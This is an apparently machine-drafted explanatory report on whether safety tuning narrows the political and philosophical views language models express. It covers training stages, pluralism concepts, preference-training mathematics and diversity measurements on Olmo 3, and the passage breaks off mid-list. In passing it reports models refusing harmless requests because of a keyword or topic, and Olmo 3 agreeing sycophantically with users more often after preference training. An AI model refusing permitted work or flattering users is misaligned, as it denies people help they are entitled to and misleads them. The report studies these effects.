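# Does Safety Tuning Narrow the Range of Political and Philosophical Views That Language Models Can Express?

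## What safety tuning does and four ways it could narrow a model's range

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers build one in two phases. Pre-training on a vast store of web pages, books and code produces a *base model*. *Post-training*, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. *Safety tuning* is the part of post-training that aims to prevent harmful output, such as abuse of an ethnic group or directions for making a weapon.

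Critics say that safety tuning also makes models less able, or less willing, to voice radical and dissenting opinions in politics and philosophy, so that people who think and write with a chatbot encounter fewer ideas than the written record contains. This complaint combines several claims that need different evidence, and one can be true of a model while another is false.

### One question, stage by stage

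Take the question "Should private property be abolished?" People have argued about it since Plato, and no experiment will settle it.

A base model responds to a question by continuing the text. The same question could open an exam paper, a pamphlet or a forum argument, so the model may produce more exam questions, a page in the style of Proudhon, or an insult. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked the base version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, 434 short controversial questions. The answers averaged 37 words and mostly took one side. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated them 2.21 out of 5 for helpfulness.

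The term "base model" has since become looser. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an unusually open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes mixing instruction data and worked reasoning into the later part of pre-training because this raised the base model's scores across benchmarks. Such a model has been trained on a good deal of assistant-style prose before post-training begins, so comparing it with its tuned version will tend to understate the effect of that prose.

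Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this as training on pairs of prompts and responses with the same next-token objective as before, so the model learns to imitate the responses. For the property question, that response is probably a tidy survey of arguments on both sides. Developers increasingly use other models to write these responses. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version of Olmo 3, they replaced answers from older OpenAI models with answers from GPT-4.1. Training on these answers can pass on whatever habits GPT-4.1 has on political questions.

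The Instruct mixture also contains refusal examples. About 5% of its prompts (110,295 of 2,152,112) come from three safety collections. These include openly harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful, which teach the model not to refuse everything. The developers also filtered out examples whose reasoning reflected what they call "Chinese political values". This filtering isn't labelled as safety tuning, but it could be relevant to how the model answers a question about private property.

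Preference training comes next. It compares two answers to the same prompt and trains the model to favour the one judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict these judgements, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without this second model.

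Harmlessness judgements belong to this stage, and the best-known set of them has serious flaws. It is part of Helpful and Harmless, a collection released in 2022 by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and then marked which of two answers was more harmful, without being given a definition of harm. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) labelled about 4,200 of the conversations that the workers had preferred. In only 11.8% did the model decline or explain the problem. In 44.5% it was harmless because it misunderstood the user or produced nonsense. The remaining 43.7% contained harmful answers that the workers had judged less harmful than the alternative.

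The audit sorted the provoking prompts into ten groups, including theft, violence, drugs and racist language, but not political radicalism. So if data like these make a model cautious about arguments against property, that caution must have spread from other topics. This is plausible, since Chehbouni and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models refused harmless requests because of a keyword or a topic.

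Newer recipes rely less on judgments of harm. Safety prompts make up about 10% of Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data, but many answers are labelled "better" just because a large model wrote them and a much smaller model wrote the alternative. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the institute's earlier recipe, had GPT-4o grade answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness. Either scheme could still rank a defence of abolishing property below a more balanced answer, if the large model tends to write balanced answers or GPT-4o tends to grade them higher.

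The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a maths problem or programming task and earns a reward if its answer passes a fixed check. Olmo 3's developers also added general chat at this stage, drawing partly on real conversations that include political debates. A question about private property can therefore come up here, even though no fixed rule can check the answer. A language model scores open-ended answers between 0 and 1 without a reference answer. The prompts for this stage have no separate safety category.

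Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 probably learn to refuse during supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, though other kinds of narrowing may have other origins. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at successive stages of training, and an AI judge decided whether each answer gave real help. On one standard set of requests, the base model gave such help 39.0% of the time, and the Instruct model did so 3.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. The figure rose after preference training and was 3.9% for the finished model. Because the test counts only substantive help, some of the base model's 61% of "safe" answers may simply have been incoherent, so the true change in disposition could be larger. The safety scores in *Tulu 3* also worsened after supervised fine-tuning,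 falling from 93.1 to 87.2 after preference training and 85.5 at the end.

### Four things "narrowing" can mean

1. **Repeated answers vary less.** Put the property question to the model a hundred times, and the hundred answers resemble one another. The usual name for this variation is *output diversity*.
2. **A single answer contains fewer views.** The model mentions socialist and liberal positions, say, and leaves out the anarchist one.
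3. **The model is less willing to argue a view on request.** A user asks for the best case for abolition and gets a refusal, a lecture, or an essay on both sides.
4. **The arguments are weaker.** The model writes the case for abolition, but it is one that no abolitionist would sign.

These can move in opposite directions, and two of them did in the Llama 2 experiment. Lake and colleagues took five answers per question from the base model and five from the chat version, and GPT-4 sorted each as yes, no, both or other. The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its five answers often disagreed. The chat model's answers averaged 412 words, agreed with one another far more, and shifted markedly towards "both". On the property question, five base answers might include an emphatic yes, three variations on no, and some nonsense, while five chat answers would be nearly the same essay, each with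 a paragraph on the abolitionists' view. The chat answers would vary less, but a person who asked only once would see more views.

Lake and colleagues also found little evidence that tuning suppresses useful information, since the base-model content missing from the chat answers was mostly of low quality. However, GPT-4 supplied the quality ratings. If GPT-4 marks down answers for being extreme or one-sided, the study cannot distinguish the loss of a radical argument from the loss of low-quality content.

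Counting the views in an answer is also hard. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics and asked models how many distinct opinions a paragraph mixing opinions contained. The models tended to count too many, so a study that uses a model to count views may overstate the variety in an essay.

A base model is a poor baseline for measuring willingness or argument quality because it hardly follows requests at all. Post-training creates the ability to write an abolitionist's brief on request, so almost any tuned model will look broader than the base model on these measures. A more informative comparison is with a model that has had the same helpfulness training but no safety training.

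### Radical positions, dissenting positions, and what is neither

A *radical position* is a view outside what most people in a society treat as acceptable, regardless of its merits or its place on the left-right scale. Anarchists want to abolish the state, and prison abolitionists want to abolish prisons. Theocrats want religious authorities to govern, while monarchists want a hereditary ruler. Hard libertarians regard taxation as theft and want government to do almost nothing. Antinatalists believe it is wrong to have children, a view that does not fit on the left-right scale. If a model readily argued for prison abolition but refused to argue for theocracy, its range would still be narrowed, but unevenly.

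The definition depends on the society. Monarchism is radical in the United States and dull in Denmark.

A *dissenting position* opposes a majority, an authority or an expert consensus, and it need not be radical. A geologist who rejects her colleagues' dating of a rock layer dissents, but her view isn't radical. Someone living under one-party rule who calls for free elections dissents from the authorities and may well agree with most of the neighbours. A model could handle one kind of position well and the other badly. For example, it might write fluently about anarchism, a standard topic in philosophy courses, but say nothing about a particular government's conduct.

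Radical positions are different from incitement and factual errors. "Society should close its prisons" is a radical position, "meet at the gate tonight and bring petrol" urges people to commit a crime, and "Norway has no prisons" is a factual error. A model can refuse to write the second and correct the third without narrowing the range of views it can express. The categories overlap in practice, because radical pamphlets sometimes incite and often get facts wrong (moderate ones get facts wrong too). But a study that combines all three in one refusal count will overstate how much opinion a model withholds.

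### The Overton window and three kinds of pluralism

The *Overton window*, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of political ideas that a society regards as acceptable at a given time. This range changes; votes for women, for example, were once outside it. Radical positions, as defined above, are the ones outside the window.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) borrowed the term for one of three ways a model might represent disagreement fairly. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add other restrictions, such as for safety. For a question $x$, the window $W(x)$ is the set of all reasonable answers. A model has *Overton pluralism* if its output covers that set, so that $\mathcal{M}(x)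 = W(x)$.

A model has *steerable pluralism* if, given a question $x$ and a perspective $a$, such as a school of political thought, it produces an answer $\mathcal{M}(x, a)$ that faithfully reflects $a$. It has *distributional pluralism* if, when asked the same question many times, it gives each answer as often as some reference population does.

The claim means very little unless the population is stated. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows why with a hypothetical case in which two groups of equal size favour an option at rates of 80% and 20%. A model that swaps the two rates still gets the overall figure of 50% right, even though it is wrong about both groups.

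Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 4% of a country's adults would abolish private property, 36% would restrict it heavily and 60% would leave it alone. The three kinds of pluralism then treat the abolitionist very differently:

| Kind of pluralism | What the model should do | What happens to the 4% view |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | Match the population's shares over many answers | It appears in about 4 answers in 100 |
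| Steerable | Argue faithfully from the perspective the user names | It appears in full on request, if developers allow that perspective |
| Overton | Present every reasonable view together | It appears only if 4% support, or the evidence for it, makes it reasonable |

The Overton row deserves the most attention because its target can exclude rare views. Sorensen and colleagues suggest defining the window by polling people and setting a minimum level of support. If that minimum were 5%, the abolitionist's view would be excluded, and the model would still satisfy Overton pluralism completely. Read strictly, the definition even forbids the view, since an answer from outside the window counts as a fault. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) states the goal even more conservatively, as covering all "socially acceptable viewpoints". Wu and Bodhwani's description is more generous. Views must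 have human support or a validated claim to be defensible, but the target need not depend on how common each one is, so a small school of thought with serious arguments might qualify. Much depends on who draws the window, which the formula doesn't specify.

This also explains how two people can disagree about whether the same chatbot is pluralistic. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) relays the suggestion that ordinary alignment is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long conversational answers usually offer a few varied perspectives. The "both" answers from Llama 2 fit that suggestion, but the anarchist's view was never among the few perspectives offered.

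### The attribution problem

If a tuned model is narrower than its base model in any of the four senses, safety tuning is not necessarily the cause. The same training runs also teach the model to be helpful, accurate, well organised and pleasant, and any of these could make it less likely to express strange opinions.

Openly published training recipes show that the effects of safety tuning are hard to separate from those of other training. When the Tülu 3 developers removed all their safety data from supervised fine-tuning, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Most of the cautious behaviour stayed, presumably because the remaining data included cautious responses written by GPT-4o and similar models. Training that has no safety component can also make a model either more or less likely to give unsafe answers. Latif and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3 that had gone straight from base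 model to reinforcement learning. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the version trained to follow precise instructions and 55.7% for the version trained on general chat.

Preference training can have a similar side effect on a model's willingness to disagree. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with its user more than twice as often after preference training, and that the rate stayed high afterwards. The pairs of large-model and small-model answers, which were meant to improve general ability, contributed more to this than the pairs that GPT had judged. A researcher who saw only the finished model could easily have attributed its reluctance to contradict people to safety tuning.

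At least for small models, this can be tested by training the same base model with and without safety data. Chehbouni and colleagues did this with three older base models, training each on only the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data and then again on both the helpfulness and harmlessness halves. They chose older models so that earlier safety training would not affect the result, which means the harmlessness data accounts for the difference between the two versions. They were studying exaggerated refusals involving demographic groups, but the same design would work for views such as anarchism or monarchism. The Tülu 3 result suggests it would be practical on newer models too, because removing the safety data barely changed most other skills. However, those tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and did not measure political range.

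Outsiders cannot run this comparison on the models that most people use. The large commercial developers publish rules of conduct for their models but rarely disclose the make-up of the training data, and outsiders cannot retrain a closed model without its safety portion. A commercial chatbot may also have hidden instructions and separate filters, so a refusal may not come from the model's training. Most studies therefore compare a base model with a fully tuned one, or audit a finished product. Neither method isolates the effect of safety tuning, because the first measures post-training as a whole and the second measures the entire product.

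## Why preference training can favour majority views: the mathematics

The mathematical objective of preference training is public, so anyone can work out what the training aims at, even for a closed commercial model. The objective determines how often a fully trained model would give each of two answers, based on how raters chose between them. If raters prefer one political view to another 60% of the time, the model can end up expressing the preferred view 98% of the time.

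### The objective and its solution

For a prompt $x$, standard RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

- $y$ is a complete answer, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives that answer.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward, a number that stands for how much raters like the answer. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the answers the model produces.
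- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it.
- $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they separate.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of separating.

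With $\beta$ at zero, the optimal model would give only the highest-scoring answer. The KL penalty discourages large departures from the reference model, which among other things keeps the text grammatical.

The solution takes a few lines, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out. Drop $x$ from the notation and put both terms under one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

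The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum over all answers, $Z$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the objective is largest exactly there. The ideal tuned model is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

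For two answers $A$ and $B$, the constant $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\times e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}.$$

### From choices to rewards: the 60/40 example

Developers turn raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a rater choosing $A$ over $B$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

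$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

The developers fit the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The fitted gap between two responses' rewards is the natural logarithm of the raters' odds of choosing one over the other. If 60% of choices go to $A$, the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405.

Let $A$ be an essay defending private property and $B$ an essay for abolishing it, and suppose these are the only possible answers. The tuned model's odds of giving $A$ rather than $B$ are the reference model's odds times $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and $\beta=1$, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so $A$ appears 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and $A$ appears 98% of the time.

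| Share of answers that defend property | Reference model even | Reference leans 60:40 to $A$ | Reference leans 60:40 to $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=10$ | 51% | 61% | 41% |
| $\beta=1$ | 60% | 69% | 50% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 98.3% | 98.9% | 97.5% |

At $\beta=10$ the model hardly changes. At $\beta=1$ the reference model's lean and the raters' lean count equally, so two 60:40 leans in the same direction produce 69%. At $\beta=0.1$ the starting point barely matters, and even a model that initially favoured abolition ends up defending property in almost every answer.

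### One coefficient, two jobs

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put this result in terms of voting. If a proportion $p$ of raters prefers $y$ to the alternative, the ideal tuned model satisfies

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}.$$

The same formula applies to DPO, which has the same ideal solution as RLHF. Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' proportions to a power between 10 and 100. At $\beta = 0.1$, where the effect is weakest, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

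Slocum and colleagues also give a version of the formula for more than two answers, assuming that the choices fit a many-option form of Bradley–Terry. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% say a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives each answer equal probability, the model would choose the minimum wage 99.996% of the time and tax cuts about once in 25 million answers.

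Their diagnosis is that the KL penalty does two things at once, since it splits into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)-H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the model writes things that the reference model would have found improbable. With one coefficient on both, a developer who wants more variety has to accept a tighter leash to the reference model as well. Slocum and colleagues give each part its own coefficient:

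$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\alpha H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\beta H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x),\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

For two answers the solution becomes $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$, and setting $\alpha=\beta$ recovers ordinary RLHF. Setting $\alpha=1$ makes the exponent on $p$ equal to 1, so training does not exaggerate the raters' proportions. In the property example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the trained model produces $A$ 60% of the time if the reference model was evenly split and 61% if it already favoured $A$ by 60:40. The reference model's lean therefore has little effect, and the minority answer keeps close to its share among raters.

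An entropy coefficient of 1 is special only because Bradley–Terry rewards are log-odds, which a coefficient of 1 turns back into the same odds. If a developer halves every reward before training, $\beta=0.1$ has the same effect that $\beta=0.2$ had before, even though no rater's opinion has changed. Published values of $\beta$ therefore mean little without the scale of the rewards.

### Is the KL penalty to blame?

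Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. That wording is slightly odd, because removing the penalty reduces diversity further. In the table, $A$'s share rises as $\beta$ falls, reaching 100% at $\beta=0$.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the pressure in the reward term instead. They follow what happens during training when a model simply maximises its average reward. If $p_i$ is the current probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage (its reward minus the current average), then

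$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

The update multiplies each answer's advantage by its probability, so common answers gain faster than rare ones of the same quality. Suppose the model defends property in 50% of answers, argues for abolishing it in 30% and writes rubbish in 20%, and raters like both kinds of essay equally. Both beat the average by the same amount, but the update for defending property is five-thirds as large as the update for abolition. Defences of property become relatively more common, which makes their next update larger still by comparison. On this account, a rare view can disappear even if no rater dislikes it.

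This equation describes training on reward alone, in an idealised setting where the model chooses whole answers directly. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a KL penalty, training instead ends with equally rewarded answers in exactly the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. The penalty protects the 30% view from the feedback loop but never raises its share. If supervised fine-tuning has already cut abolition to 1 answer in 100, equal approval from raters will not make it more common relative to its rival.

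GX-Chen and colleagues argue that when rewards are unequal, the usual settings produce a target distribution with a single peak. At $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal answers more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. A better training algorithm would not help, because a perfect one would reach that same target. Larger values of $\beta$ can preserve several peaks, but they also make low-reward answers more likely.

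Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one, doesn't help much either, although many researchers had expected it to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the solution for that case as $\pi(y)=\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-r(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the 60/40 example with $\beta=0.1$ and an even reference model, $A$ would get about 89% of answers, which is less than 98% but still far above 60%.

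*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same solution to prove that KL regularisation *prevents* collapse. The proof is correct. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, the tuned model does too, because multiplying by $e^{r/\beta}$ cannot turn a positive probability into zero. A person who asks a chatbot one question will not notice the difference between a probability of zero and one in a million, but the difference matters to anyone who hopes to draw out a rare view with a different prompt or more training.

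### "Majority" means the raters' majority

The formula can also promote a rare view. Suppose the reference model argues for abolition in only 4% of answers, but raters prefer those answers to opposing ones 60% of the time. At $\beta=1$, abolition rises to about 6% of answers. At $\beta=0.1$ it rises to 71%, and it becomes the more common view at any $\beta$ below about 0.13. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise describe $\beta$ as determining whether the model favours a common answer with a lower reward or a rare answer with a higher one.

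Preference training therefore amplifies the majority view among the people or models who did the rating, whether or not that view dominates the training text or the country. If the raters were all anarchists, training would push the model towards anarchist views and suppress liberal ones just as effectively.

Recent training recipes may use a single language model in place of a panel of human raters. When human raters split 60 to 40, the minority's preference still appears in the data. If the judge model picks the survey of both sides over the one-sided essay 99 times in 100, the odds in favour of the survey at $\beta=0.1$ are $99^{10}$, or about $10^{20}$, to 1.

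### One reward for a divided public

A 60/40 split can arise in two very different populations. Everyone could be nearly indifferent and pick $A$ six times in ten, or 60% of people could always pick $A$ while the other 40%, convinced abolitionists, always pick $B$. Bradley–Terry gives the same reward gap of 0.405 in both cases, so the reward model cannot capture how strongly a large minority feels.

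Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this into a theorem. When a population contains groups with different preferences, a single reward model learns the average of those preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. For a group with share $\eta$, they show that the distance between the shared reward and the group's own reward is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{4D},$$

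where $\epsilon$ measures how far the group's preferences stand apart from everyone else's, and $D$ is a limit on the size of the features the reward model uses. Small and unusual groups fare worst. The mismatch carries over to the finished model, and the minimum loss to the group grows in proportion to $1/\beta^2$ as the penalty weakens.

Chakraborty and colleagues illustrated this with film reviews. In their preference data, 80% of the raters liked positive reviews and 20% liked short ones. After training, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, wrote positive but long reviews, although short, positive ones would have satisfied both groups. In a second test, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times larger than the other, accuracy was 72%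 for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance.

The paper accurately calls its theorem an impossibility result, but the term sounds more alarming than the finding is. The theorem compares the shared model with one built for the group alone, and any compromise between people who want opposite things will do worse in that comparison. The compromise doesn't necessarily leave out the minority's view, since a fair survey of both positions might include everyone's view without being anyone's favourite.

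Another voting result suggests that compromise answers may do well. Siththaranjan and colleagues found in 2024 that when raters judge by different standards, reward learning in effect carries out a Borda count (cited in Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*). In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and an option gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Suppose 100 raters rank three answers to the property question. Fifty-five put the defence of property first, the survey second and the case for abolition last. The other 45 put the survey first, abolition second and the defence last. The survey wins with 145 points, against 110 for the defence and 45 for abolition, even though 55 of the 100 raters prefer the defence to the survey.

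This could plausibly explain the "both" answers that Lake and colleagues found in Llama 2, though nobody has shown that it does. A low $\beta$ would then make nearly every answer a survey of views. The formula treats a whole answer as one unit, so it doesn't measure how many views the answer contains.

### Raters like what sounds familiar

The accounts so far take the raters' preferences as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the preferences themselves lean towards the conventional. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before and tend to believe statements that are easy to read. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in preference data *typicality bias*, and they model it by adding a term to the reward:

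$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\text{noise}.$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, and the log-probability under a base model stands in for how typical the text is. (They write $\alpha$ for $\lambda$.) Feeding this reward into the solution above gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

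If $\lambda$ is positive, the exponent on the reference model is above 1, so answers that were already common become more common, even when they are no better than the alternatives. For example, with $\lambda=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, two essays of equal merit that started at 60:40 would end at 94:6.

The value 0.57 comes from *Verbalized Sampling*, which uses 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same score for correctness, but raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of $\lambda$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each give or take 0.07. The direction of the effect looks solid. Its size in a real training run is much less certain, because the estimate uses the average probability per token (a word or piece of a word) and the formula uses the probability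 of the whole answer. Answers matched on correctness can also differ in other ways, and raters may have preferred typical answers because they were clearer.

This bias is rather worrying for radical positions because it can occur even when raters aren't hostile to them. A rater with an open mind about abolishing property could mark the essay down because its vocabulary is odd and its premises take effort to follow. Familiar radical arguments might escape the bias, since a base model can predict them well, as it can with the many anarchist pamphlets that sound alike. The bias would fall hardest on unfamiliar arguments, whatever their politics.

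### How far the result reaches

These formulas describe an ideal end point, but real training often stops short of it or uses a different objective. The equation for $\pi^*$ holds only with the KL penalty, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage has no such penalty, and that some versions of the model lose much of their diversity before preference training starts.

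Supervised fine-tuning needs a separate explanation because its objective has no exponent that would sharpen the distribution of answers. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, which is 52% for a 60/40 split and about 97% for the 98/2 split. They prove that a model and its training data differ on this measure by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. More data of the right kind can therefore bring a fine-tuned model's variety closer to that of the data's source, whether that is the public or GPT-4.1. Adding preference data doesn't have this effect, because it only makes the reward model fit the 60/40 split more exactly.

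Amplifying the majority preference is sometimes right. If 60% of raters prefer the correct date of a battle, a model that gives that date 98% of the time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error. But careless errors and considered disagreement look the same in the reward model's training data, so the exponent suppresses both.

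The result also applies to any preference, whether or not it concerns safety, including a slight one for one synonym over another. Safety tuning enters only through the reward, where a judgement about harm can add to or subtract from the other terms. Because these terms add, their effects on the odds multiply. If concern about harm takes 0.1 off the reward for the abolitionist essay, its odds fall by a factor of 2.7 at $\beta=0.1$ and by a factor of about 22,000 at $\beta=0.01$. Slight unease among raters, or a slight dislike of long sentences, could thus have a large effect.

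Each calculation concerns one prompt. "Should private property be abolished?" and "Write the best case for abolishing private property" are different prompts with different candidate answers, and *Verbalized Sampling* relies on different prompts collapsing to different peaks. When the prompt requests the essay, raters choose between a good abolitionist essay and a bad one, or between an essay and a refusal. Whether the model writes the essay or refuses depends on which they prefer. If 80% prefer the essay to the refusal, the same exponent that nearly eliminated abolition from the answers to the question makes the essay almost certain. If 60% prefer the refusal, the model refuses 98% of the time. The calculations also treat prompts as independent, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so caution learned on one question may spread to another.

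## Comparing models before and after tuning

The mathematics of preference training describes what an ideal training run would produce. To see what real training does, researchers give a base model and its tuned versions the same prompt many times and compare how much the answers vary.

Comparing a model before and after tuning only works with open models. The developer has to release the base model, and ideally also a *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the model) from the end of each training stage. Researchers also need a numerical measure of variety, and their choice of measure affects the result more than one might expect.

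### Measuring variety

Many measures start from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a small separate model computes for each answer. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the *mean embedding distance* is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

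$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

The *Vendi score* turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. Arrange the similarities in a $K\times K$ matrix, divide it by $K$ and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$. These add up to 1 and behave roughly like the shares of separate groups of answers. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big),$$

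which runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to $K$, when no two have anything in common. Suppose four answers form two identical pairs, and the pairs are unrelated to each other. The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is exactly 2.

The *contradiction score* uses a natural language inference classifier, a model that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, researchers subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication and average the result over both directions. The score is one minus the mean of these values across all pairs. It is 0 if the answers all imply one another, 1 if they are neutral on balance, and above 1 if contradiction outweighs implication.

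The measures can disagree, as four made-up answers show (assuming a perfect classifier):

| Four answers | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Two identical pairs on one subject, with opposite conclusions | 0.20 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 4 | 1 |

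The third row is the political case. An essay for abolishing property and an essay against it share a subject and most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings are close. The similarity between the opposing essays is set at 0.7, which is realistic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a common embedding model to compare answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. A model that argued each side half the time would therefore look rather uniform on the embedding measures.

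The contradiction score suits this case better, but it is crude in practice. The classifiers were trained on single sentences, so researchers compare the two answers sentence by sentence, first with first, second with second, and so on. Two essays that make the same points in a different order will look unrelated.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos and colleagues used all of these measures on 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They gave the models 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, maths, stories and contested topics, with about 500 prompts for most tasks. Each model answered each prompt 16 times. The checkpoints come from one base model and three lines of training:

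- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** answers directly. Its training started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and continued on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It then went through the same two later stages.
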